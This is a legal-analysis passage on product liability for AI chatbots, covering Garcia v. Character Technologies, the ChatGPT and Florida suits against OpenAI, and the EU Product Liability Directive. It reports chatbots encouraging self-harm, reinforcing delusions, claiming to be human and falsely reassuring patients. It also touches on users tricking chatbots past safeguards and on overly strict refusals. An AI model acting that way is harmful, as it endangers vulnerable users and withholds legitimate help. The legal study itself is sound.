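A chatbot's rare bad answers are hard to place in this list, but "design defect" describes them better than "manufacturing defect". Suppose a model encourages self-harm in one conversation out of 10,000, although its developer's published rules forbid this. Every copy of the model has the same tendency, which comes from how the developer trained it. A claimant would still prefer to treat that conversation as a faulty unit, because proving a manufacturing defect doesn't require weighing costs and benefits.

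### Why courts left out ideas and most software

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the leading chatbot case, the *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida reviews how courts have defined a product. Florida, like many states, follows the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. The Restatement gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but does not define the term. A later version defines a product as tangible personal property, and adds that other things, such as electricity, count if people distribute and use them in a similar way.

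Courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products. One rejected a mother's claim that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and another refused to apply strict liability to the words and pictures in Dungeons & Dragons books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide to decide what to eat. The federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable, partly because such liability might make authors afraid to share ideas. But it distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass, and suggested that software might be a product if it fails to work as designed.

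Under that reasoning, it is fairly easy to see a narrow algorithm as a product. A program that calculates insulin doses works like an instrument, and nobody would call a wrong dose an idea. A chatbot is harder to classify because people use it for its words, and it usually does harm through words. Companies also provide chatbots online, which makes them look like services. Courts have disagreed about social media for similar reasons. (The European Union has avoided this dispute by writing software into its definition of a product.)

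### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. According to his mother's complaint, he became dependent on it within months, withdrew from other activities, and had some romantic or sexual conversations with the characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

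The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of it proceed, including the product liability claims. She held that the app counted as a product for claims about faults in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas it conveyed. The alleged defects included that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. The complaint also objected to what the characters said, but Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects.

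She drew on a Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit a pedestrian. The pedestrian blamed the design of Lyft's app for distracting the driver, and the court treated the app as a product because the claim did not concern any idea the app expressed. That comparison works well for age checks, which a company can add without changing anything the chatbot says.

The comparison is weaker for mannerisms. Character.AI's characters typed "Uhm" and often insisted that they were real people. The company may have designed them to do this, but users experienced it as words. Training influences everything a language model writes, so if training counts as design, almost any complaint about content can be reframed as one about design. If training does not count, the "product" is mainly the interface and the safeguards, and the general-purpose model is largely outside product liability. Conway did not have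 to choose between these readings, but a court judging a general-purpose model will probably have to.

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the chatbot's speech. Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' rights, but said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech, which left the question open. The company had compared the output to video games and social media without explaining what made it expressive in the same way. Conway cited an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

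The negligence claim also survived. Conway held that the defendants owed a duty of care because they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. She dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. The case settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

### What the ruling settled

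Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so, like Judge Lin in the Workday case, she had to assume that the complaint's factual allegations were true and decide only whether the law would then provide a remedy. She did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused Sewell's death, and a jury never heard the evidence. She could also have changed her mind later in the case about whether the app was a product or its output was speech.

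Conway's ruling does not bind other courts, even in Florida, because a federal judge can only predict how a state's highest court would apply state law. No appeals court reviewed it either. The free speech organisation FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that defendants in federal court usually cannot appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. FIRE also calls her analysis of the First Amendment "cursory".

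Lawyers have described the result in quite different ways. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* treats it as a change in the law, whereas the Mondaq article says that whether the chatbot was a product "remained open". Mondaq's summary understates the ruling, because Conway answered that question for the purposes of the motion. But one trial court's provisional answer is weak support for the new legal status that Morrison Foerster's title claims. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that the ruling would encourage more lawsuits, whatever their chances of eventual success.

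### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. Coordination brings related cases before one judge, who can decide common legal questions once.

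San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) calls the consolidated cases the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but this name is not a finding that ChatGPT is a product. According to the plaintiffs' breakdown of eight of the cases, relayed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, two of them minors. More suits have followed, including four that a legal advocacy group filed in October and expected to join the proceeding. The total had reached 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

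No court appears to have ruled yet in the coordinated cases on whether ChatGPT is a product, or on whether the First Amendment or Section 230 protects OpenAI. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge allowed a separate case about a murder-suicide to continue alongside a similar state case, but that decision was procedural.

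Even if a court rules that the chatbot is not a product, the families could still pursue negligence claims. In the earlier *Social Media Cases* (2023), California's Los Angeles County Superior Court rejected the product liability claims but let negligence claims go ahead. To prove negligence, the families would have to show that OpenAI was careless, which is harder than proving a defect alone, though internal documents about safety testing might help them.

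### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) includes claims of strict liability for a design defect, negligence, public nuisance, and breaches of the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. That law covers "any good or service", so Florida could win under it even if ChatGPT is not a product. It allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

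The case is still at an early stage. In September a federal judge returned it to the state courts (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later Florida asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*). The state filed this request in Highlands County (WLRN, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*). There was no sign of a ruling on it by early December.

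Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to use the complaint as a playbook whether or not it succeeds. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). That is a sensible way for a state to avoid the dispute over products, but a law against deception mostly controls what a company says about its chatbot, so a company with a dangerous chatbot could comply by promising less.

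OpenAI argues in three federal suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

### Section 230

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people can rarely sue a social network over a user's post. The protection does not cover content that the service itself created or developed, even in part.

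A chatbot composes its answers, so it is hard to call them somebody else's information. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content would not be protected, but the Court did not decide the point. A developer could reply that the model learned from text other people wrote, but most authors also learn from other people's writing.

The defence is more plausible where another user has shaped the chatbot. Character.AI lets users write a character's name, description and definition and then share the character, so the company might argue that any harm came from the creator's text. Garcia alleged, however, that custom characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. Conway did not rule on Section 230 in the order, so *Garcia* offers no precedent for either side.

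### Two tests for a defective design

Courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if the dangers of its design outweigh the benefits. In many states, the claimant must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

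Florida's complaint relies on both tests. It argues that ordinary consumers do not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, which seems right. Expectations about other failures are less clear. Most users know chatbots make mistakes, but it is hard to say how often an ordinary person expects a wrong answer about chest pain. California's Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that juries should use the consumer-expectation test only where everyday experience lets them judge how safe a product should be.

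A company's marketing can raise these expectations. The complaint quotes Altman promoting one model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". As with medical device law, a developer that makes modest claims may therefore be in a better position, but only under the consumer-expectation test, because such claims do not reduce the dangers that a court weighs under the risk-utility test.

California and Florida, the states with the most prominent cases, are relatively favourable to claimants. California's Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's Supreme Court refused in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) to make claimants prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

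Florida's complaint also lists human extinction among the risks of ChatGPT. The allegation would be of little use to a jury, because the risk would outweigh any benefit and nobody has suffered the injury.

### The price of a safeguard

Suppose a chatbot causes an average of five serious harms a year, and a court values each at $10 million. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year would reduce the average to two. It would prevent $30 million of expected harm a year, for a net benefit of $28 million. On these figures, leaving out the safeguard looks like both a design defect and negligence.

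But the safeguard will also refuse some useful conversations. It might cut off a novelist writing about suicide or a nurse asking about overdoses. If the average wrongly refused conversation is worth 50 cents to the user, the safeguard stops being worthwhile at 56 million wrong refusals a year. Suppose it makes 100 million, while a milder version costs the same to run and prevents slightly less harm but makes only 10 million.

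| Per year | Strict safeguard | Milder safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harms prevented | 3 | 2.5 |
| Value of preventing them | $30 million | $25 million |
| Running cost | $2 million | $2 million |
| Useful conversations refused | 100 million | 10 million |
| Value lost to users | $50 million | $5 million |
| Net benefit | −$22 million | $18 million |

The developer could defend leaving out the strict safeguard but not leaving out both safeguards. A claimant's lawyer should therefore look for the safeguard with the fewest side effects, which may not be the one that prevents the most harm.

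Real figures would be much less certain. If the true average is five harms a year, about one year in eight will have two or fewer by chance, so a single good year would not prove the safeguard works. The parties would have to rely on tests with simulated or recorded conversations. The value of a refused conversation is even harder to estimate and is not always positive. A refusal could also cause harm if a teenager in distress takes it as a rejection. Juries do not usually calculate a net benefit like this, but the example shows which facts the two sides would dispute.

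### A reasonable alternative design for a trained model

An engineer who criticises a fuel tank can usually design a better one, but a trained model has no equivalent part to replace, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that the developer adjusted together. More training might make the model less likely to discuss self-harm, but it might also make it worse at discussing grief.

The most convincing alternatives are often outside the model, such as age checks, limits on long sessions, and a second program that screens conversations and refers people to a crisis line. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, make an argument of this kind in one of the San Francisco cases. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that they allege in their complaint that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations, since it already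 blocked requests for copyrighted material. The copyright blocking is good evidence that OpenAI could interrupt conversations, but weaker evidence that the same method would work for self-harm, because a request for song lyrics is easier to recognise than a gradual decline over months.

An earlier version of the model could also serve as the alternative design. If the developer's own tests showed that the old version was less likely to agree with a user's delusions, the developer would struggle to argue that a safer model was impossible. It might respond that the old version was worse at everything else, and the court would again have to weigh risks against benefits.

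Developers often add safeguards after a death. Federal courts generally don't allow claimants to use these as proof of a defect, partly because companies might otherwise avoid adding them. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases. The San Francisco families may therefore be able to point to OpenAI's later safeguards as alternative designs, although they would still have to show that the safeguards were feasible earlier.

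### Causation when answers vary

A claimant has to show that the defect caused the dangerous answer and that the answer contributed to the injury. Saved conversations make part of this easier to prove than in most product cases because they record exactly what the chatbot wrote, but they do not show what it would have written with a better design.

An expert could estimate whether a safeguard would have prevented a dangerous reply by running the saved conversation many times with and without it. Suppose the original model gives a dangerous reply in 400 of 1,000 runs, and the model with the safeguard does so in 40. The safeguard would then have prevented about 90% of the dangerous replies, so it would more likely than not have prevented the one at issue. If it reduced the number only to 300, it would have prevented 25%, and the claim would probably fail for lack of causation. The claim might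 fail even if the safeguard cost so little that every developer should have used it.

As with the hiring tool, the rerun requires the old model and prompt, but it also requires whatever information the chatbot had stored about the user. It works best for a single reply. In a conversation that lasted months, an early change would have led the user to write something different, and a rerun can't show what that would have been. An expert can simulate the user with another model, but a jury might reasonably doubt whether the simulation behaves like a particular 14-year-old.

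Proving that the chatbot's answers caused the injury is harder still. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide, and people who confide in a chatbot may already be unwell. Defendants will point to a person's illness, family circumstances or other online activity. In *Garcia*, a therapist who did not know about Character.AI attributed Sewell's problems to social media. The chatbot does not have to be the only cause, but the jury needs some way to separate its effect from those of other causes.

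A failure-to-warn claim raises a different question about causation. Garcia alleged that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known its dangers. Under Florida law, the claim fails if the person did not read the warnings the company gave. Conway did not require Garcia to show that she normally followed warnings.

### The general-purpose model as a component

Character Technologies trained its own model and sold its own app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. When one company is responsible for both, it hardly matters whether the defect is in the model or the app. The distinction becomes very important when a vendor builds a companion app on another developer's model.

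Under the component-part doctrine, the maker of a part is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations. In the first, the part itself was defective and caused the harm. The second requires three things:

1. The part's maker substantially participated in integrating it into the design of the finished product.
2. The integration made the finished product defective.
3. That defect caused the harm.

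Garcia used this doctrine against Google, and Conway let the claim proceed. Google argued that Character.AI contained none of its proprietary parts. Conway agreed that the claim would fail if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had published. But Garcia also alleged that the founders had invented the underlying model and started building it while they worked at Google, and that Google had contributed intellectual property. Conway cited Google's cloud services and processors as evidence of substantial participation. Garcia alleged that Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without them.

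The reasoning about cloud services seems stretched. A factory can't operate without electricity either, but the electricity company doesn't help design the factory's products. Conway's comparison with another case makes the reasoning harder to follow, because the company in that case had designed car seats together with the carmaker and was still found not to have substantially participated in integrating them into the car. The allegation that the model came from Google is a much better reason to treat Google as a component maker. The case settled, so neither argument was tested at trial.

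The outcome for a vendor's companion app would depend on where the fault arises. If the developer's model encourages self-harm even when the vendor gives it ordinary instructions and uses the recommended safeguards, the model itself is probably defective. The same problem would then appear in other vendors' applications, and a claimant could check for it there.

Now suppose the model is safe under ordinary instructions, but the vendor tells it to act as a devoted lover, never to break character and never to mention a helpline. The vendor then sells the app to 13-year-olds. The integration is defective, and the vendor is the obvious defendant. The developer would be liable for the integration only if it had substantially participated in it, for example by sending engineers to tune the character. Selling the same access to thousands of customers would probably not be enough.

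Many cases will fall between these two. The developer might have been able to train its model to ignore such instructions when a user mentions suicide, so a claimant could argue that the model's obedience is a defect. The developer would reply that obedience makes the model useful in other companies' products. Under the Restatement, raw materials such as sand and gravel cannot have a defective design, because only the buyer's use makes them dangerous. A general-purpose model is about as versatile as a raw material, but the risk-utility test suits it better because its developer designs it and can change how it responds to a suicidal user in every application at once.

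The developer can also argue that the vendor altered the component if the vendor downloaded an open-weight model and trained away its safeguards. This defence is much weaker for a closed model that runs on the developer's own servers. Courts usually ask whether a product was defective when it left the maker's control, but a closed model never leaves, and the developer may have updated it shortly before the injury. That continuing control should make it easier to hold the developer responsible for defects in the model, but it does not show that the developer helped to integrate the model into any particular app.

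Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help. Conway let this claim proceed because Garcia alleged that Google's researchers had warned of the dangers and that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. Conway distinguished this from offering services to everyone on the same terms. A developer that sells only general access to its model could cite that distinction in its defence.

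### Speech, misuse and innovation

FIRE is concerned because courts have long protected films, games and books from claims like Garcia's. A chatbot's developer can argue for the same protection a novelist has when a distressed reader acts on a book, and users lose access to ideas if the developer becomes too cautious. Requirements such as age checks partly address this concern because they do not depend on any idea in the conversation. The First Amendment's protection also has limits where words cause foreseeable physical harm. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), California's Supreme Court upheld liability against a radio station whose contest had sent teenagers racing across Los Angeles, with fatal results.

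One of the newest San Francisco cases may test this distinction. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes the suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father says that ChatGPT's discussions of "flourishing", a concept from Greek philosophy, led his son to believe that a good character meant suffering. A claim that those ideas were dangerous would closely resemble the failed claims about books and games. It would be more promising to claim that the product continued such conversations with a child who showed signs of distress.

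The objection about misuse is strongest when a third person commits a crime. In the Florida State University cases, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This is close to the telephone maker's defence. The widow of one victim has argued that OpenAI cannot use free speech as a defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The factual issue is whether ChatGPT did more than supply information the gunman could have found in a library.

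Product law requires makers to take reasonable account of misuse they can foresee, and a teenager who confides in a friendly chatbot is barely misusing it. A user who spends an hour tricking the chatbot into ignoring its safeguards has a weaker claim. Courts can reduce damages where the user was partly at fault, though this is awkward when the user was a child in crisis.

The last worry is that lawsuits will stop companies from offering useful products. Eric Goldman's blog mentions the possibility that plaintiffs' lawyers will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". OpenAI and Google seem likely to survive because they can afford to defend themselves and settle, but a small vendor could fail after one large verdict. Defenders of liability answer that the risk-utility test counts a product's benefits, so a company does not have to remove every danger.

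This answer is incomplete because only injured people sue. In the invented example, the strict safeguard costs users $50 million in refused conversations, but none of them will sue over an unanswered question. The developer can avoid $30 million in expected damages by spending $2 million, so it will probably adopt the strict safeguard even though the milder one is better for users as a whole. It may lose some customers, but competitors facing the same lawsuits will have a similar reason to refuse such conversations.

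Courts may also disagree. Bernard and Hendrix count nine state courts that will consider many of the same claims against OpenAI, in addition to the coordinated cases in California. A developer can change its safeguards by location, but it may find it cheaper to follow the strictest ruling everywhere.

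## The European Union's product liability directive and general-purpose models

American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. In the European Union, legislators have largely settled the question. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) imposes strict liability for defective products, and its definition of a product includes software. It replaces a directive from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (The published text said 9 December until a correction in May 2026.)

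A directive sets out what member states' laws must contain, so an injured person sues under national law. Member states may not make their laws stricter or more lenient than this directive, except on a few points.

### Software and its advice

The directive covers software whether a customer installs it, uses it through the cloud or pays for it by subscription, so a developer gains little by describing its chatbot as an online service. In a recital, one of the introductory passages that courts use to interpret the articles, the European Parliament and Council list AI systems as an example of software and treat their providers as manufacturers.

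The directive's definitions almost certainly cover the models inside AI systems, though the recital doesn't mention them. A general-purpose model is software. It is also a component, which means any item, "tangible or intangible", that is part of a product or connected to one. The supply has to be commercial but can be free of charge. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "placing on the market" under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act includes offering a model through a programming interface. The guidelines do not govern the directive, but the directive defines the phrase broadly enough to allow the same reading.

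It is less certain whether the directive covers a chatbot's advice, because the same recital excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old directive in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper column mistakenly told readers to treat pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the physical paper.

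The better view is that the directive covers harm caused by a chatbot's medical answer. A newspaper only carries its author's advice, while software generates an answer by running, and the recital accepts that software can cause damage "through its execution". It would also be strange for legislators to name AI systems and then exclude everything language models write. But the Court of Justice has not ruled on this, and developers will presumably argue in the first chatbot cases that such an answer, like a newspaper's advice, is just information.

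### When the developer is liable alongside the vendor

A manufacturer is a company that develops a product, has someone else make it, or sells it under its own name. The vendor of a health application is the application's manufacturer, and the developer of the model inside it is the model's manufacturer.

Under the directive, the vendor of an application is liable for defects in the model it uses as well as in its own work. The model's developer is also liable if the vendor integrated the model or agreed to its integration, and a defect in the model made the application defective. The directive doesn't require the claimant to show that the developer helped design the application, whereas the American component-part doctrine can.

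The vendor and the developer can each be liable to the claimant for the full amount. If the damage is €200,000 and the vendor is bankrupt, the developer has to pay all of it. No contract can limit this liability towards the injured person. If the vendor pays, it can try to recover money from the developer under national law.

Under the directive, a small software company can agree with a manufacturer that uses its software that the manufacturer will not seek to recover from it compensation it has paid out. With general-purpose models, however, the small company is often the buyer. National law determines whether a large developer can put a similar term in its standard contract. In *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), Irish researchers expected such problems and suggested official contract templates for the supply of general-purpose models.

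The developer has a defence if the defect comes from the application's design or the vendor's instructions. For example, if the vendor's system prompt tells the model to calm anxious patients and the model falsely reassures one, the developer can argue that the prompt caused the false reassurance.

When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, who could arguably be sued under the directive.

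### Injuries, property and lost data

Only people can claim for their own damage under the directive, and only for three kinds:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use professionally

Psychological harm is the most relevant of these for companion chatbots. A teenager who develops clinical depression because of a defective chatbot could claim the cost of therapy, but one who is only upset by it could not. National law determines whether parents can also claim, and whether anyone receives money for pain and suffering.

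Data loss matters more for AI agents. If an agent wipes a freelance designer's laptop, she can claim the cost of restoring her family photos but not her client files. She gets nothing for the photos if she can download them again for free. Data leaks fall under data protection law instead. The new rules no longer exclude the first €500 of property damage, as Januschewsky notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

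### What people may expect from a model

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large is entitled to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product and how people can foreseeably use it.

Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. A developer that knows millions of people ask its chatbot about their health would therefore struggle to argue that it offered the chatbot only for writing and coding. That argument works better under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which depends on the manufacturer's statements. Disclaimers are also less useful under the directive, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

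Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning. The legislators add in a recital that if a manufacturer designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The claimant does not have to identify an engineer's mistake that caused a dangerous answer.

A claimant who cannot inspect the model can still point to how the company advertised the product, what she asked and what it answered. It is harder to decide how many wrong answers the public has to accept, since nobody can reasonably expect a chatbot to be right every time and the directive doesn't set an acceptable error rate. A claimant also can't prove a defect merely by showing that the developer later released a safer model.

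### Getting evidence from the companies

A claimant who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. In a claim about a chatbot, a saved conversation and a medical report might be enough. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets by, for example, limiting who sees a document. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm survey, notes that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many member states, so companies may have to disclose some internal legal discussions.

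The defendant may have to compile or sort its existing evidence into new documents. A court could require a developer to produce a readable summary of its safety tests, but it is less clear that the court could require the developer to run a new experiment on an old version of the model.

The duty to disclose applies only to evidence that the defendant has, and the directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties. A claimant who sues only the vendor may find that it has the prompts and complaints but has never seen the developer's tests, so it usually makes sense to sue both companies.

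Disclosure may still leave the claimant with thousands of pages and no explanation of why the model answered as it did. She has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the court will presume some of these in the situations below.

| Situation | What the court presumes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The defect | A developer withholds its medical test results |
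| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The defect | A medical application lacks logs that the law requires |
| The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use | The defect | An application tells a patient to take 100 tablets instead of one |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | A patient given ten times the right insulin dose develops low blood sugar |
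| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or causation is likely | The defect, causation or both | An expert can't explain why a model reassured a patient |

The last presumption matters most for general-purpose models, because their worst answers are often fluent and plausible, with no obvious malfunction. The recital on proof lists machine learning as a source of complexity, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to show that her difficulties in proving the case are excessive. She still has to show that a defect or causation is likely, and the defendant can rebut any of the presumptions.

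*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a technical survey, describes the directive as a significant route to compensation for harm from defective agents but predicts disputes about how to prove a defect in complex, adaptive systems. That seems right, because the directive's presumptions lower the standard of proof without defining an acceptable model.

### Open-source models and unknown defects

The directive does not cover free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a small language model as a hobby is exempt. If a vendor builds that model into a paid application, the vendor, not the student, is liable for the model's defects.

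The exemption is harder to apply to a company that publishes an open-weight model to attract customers to its paid services, because giving the model away does not by itself make the supply non-commercial. Januschewsky, who builds software in Austria, suspects that the business context matters more than the model being free. Some open-weight licences also restrict how people may use the model, whereas a recital of the directive describes free and open-source software as software that people can freely use, modify and redistribute.

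Under the state-of-the-art defence, a manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This means the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, regardless of what the company knew. If a model stays under the developer's control, knowledge that becomes accessible during that control also counts.

A developer can hardly argue that scientists have yet to discover that language models give wrong medical advice. It might argue that no available test could have revealed one rare failure, triggered by an unusual combination of symptoms. The claimant could answer that testing with an ordinary set of simulated patients would have revealed it. The outcome depends largely on whether the "defect" is the general tendency to give wrong advice or the specific failure, and the directive does not specify which.

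Member states can depart from this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A claimant might therefore win in Finland but lose in Germany on the same facts.

### Updates after sale

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they placed the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software they still control, including an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. They keep control as long as they can supply updates.

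Under the directive, a developer that replaces the model on its servers is liable for defects that the new version introduces. The vendor of an application that uses the model is probably liable too, because it agreed to let the developer supply the software. A vendor can avoid unexpected changes by keeping its application on a fixed version of the model, but it then risks liability for missing a safety improvement.

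Products placed on the market before the start date remain under the old law. Jones Day warns in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules. For a chatbot released in November, replacing the model with a much more capable one might do so, but a minor correction probably would not.

### A vendor that fine-tunes the model

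Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as a manufacturer of the modified product. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
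2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Suppose a vendor downloads an open-weight model from a commercial developer and fine-tunes it on 50,000 conversations between doctors and patients. The model becomes friendlier but also more likely to dismiss serious symptoms. The fine-tuning has increased the risk, but the developer may have foreseen the change, because developers publish open-weight models partly so that others can adapt them. If the developer's risk assessment lists medical fine-tuning, the modification is harder to call substantial.

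This hardly matters for the vendor, which is already the manufacturer of the application. The vendor may argue that a modifier is not liable for defects in a part that the modification did not affect. That defence suits a refurbished car with a new engine and faulty old brakes, but it fits a fine-tuned model less well, because fine-tuning can change parameters throughout the model. Even if the vendor shows that the original model gives the same bad answer, the vendor remains liable for using a defective component.

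The developer's liability depends on where the defect arose and who controlled the fine-tuning. If the vendor trained the model on its own computers, the developer can escape liability by proving that the dangerous tendency probably wasn't there when it released the model. If the vendor used the developer's fine-tuning service, the developer authorised the modification, so it can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose later.

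An open licence that permits fine-tuning complicates this distinction, because a manufacturer's control includes modifications that it "authorises or consents" to. If every open licence counted as consent, developers would be responsible for changes they never see. According to a recital, a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible, and courts may reason similarly about fine-tuning.

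A vendor can remove a model's safeguards with far less computing power than the threshold for becoming the model's provider under the AI Act. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that, because the Act doesn't draw a clear boundary between a model and a system, it is also unclear who has the provider's duties after a modification. That boundary matters less under the directive, which covers both finished products and components.

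### The heart-attack application in Germany

Suppose a German vendor launches the heart-attack application from the earlier sections in January 2027, using an American developer's model. In February the developer updates the model. A man in Hamburg then describes his chest pain, and the application tells him he has probably pulled a muscle. He waits until the next day, and a heart attack permanently damages his heart.

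The man sues both companies and shows the court the saved conversation. The directive clearly covers this kind of injury, and he can claim for treatment and lost income. The court orders the vendor to disclose its prompts and nightly test results, and the developer to disclose its medical tests of both versions.

The court should consider the application's purpose. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, its failure to do so counts towards a finding of defect. One missed heart attack is not enough to prove a defect, because doctors miss some too. But if the vendor's own tests show that the application's rate of dangerous answers doubled after the update, the man has a good case that it was defective.

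The case against the developer is harder to make. The developer will argue that the public expects no particular skill in cardiology from a general-purpose model, and that the vendor chose to use it that way. Health questions are a foreseeable use of such a model, so the man's best evidence would be that the new version also dismisses chest pain in other applications and under ordinary prompts. If the new version only follows the vendor's reassuring prompt more closely than the old one did, the application may be defective even though the model is not.

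The man must also link the defect to his injury. Suppose an expert reruns the conversation 1,000 times with each version, and the new model gives the false reassurance 400 times and the old one 160 times. The update then accounts for 240 of the 400 bad answers, or 60%. German courts normally require something close to certainty, so 60% would probably not be enough. Under the presumption for complex cases, it might be enough to make causation "likely", although the directive gives no percentage.

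The presumption would help the claimant less in proving the remaining causal links. He has to show that he would have gone to hospital if the application had told him to, and that earlier treatment would have protected his heart. Proving either requires ordinary evidence about him and his illness, which a court may not consider excessively difficult to provide.

If a claimant proves his case against both the vendor and the developer, either may have to pay the full amount. Neither can avoid liability through the update, the vendor by arguing that the developer made it or the developer by arguing that it came after the launch.

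### Losses outside the directive

Nobody can claim under the directive for discrimination alone. If a general-purpose model wrongly ranks a woman below male job applicants, she has lost a chance of a job but has not suffered injury or property damage. She would have to use national anti-discrimination law, where the directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions would not apply. If the rejection led to diagnosed depression, the directive would recognise that as damage, but she would still have to persuade a court that an unfair ranking counts as a lack of safety.

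The directive also excludes pure financial loss. If a chatbot gives a man bad tax advice and he has to pay an €8,000 penalty, he cannot recover it under these rules, however defective the chatbot is. He may still have a claim in contract or negligence. He could recover €8,000 in lost wages under the directive if they resulted from an injury caused by a defective medical chatbot.

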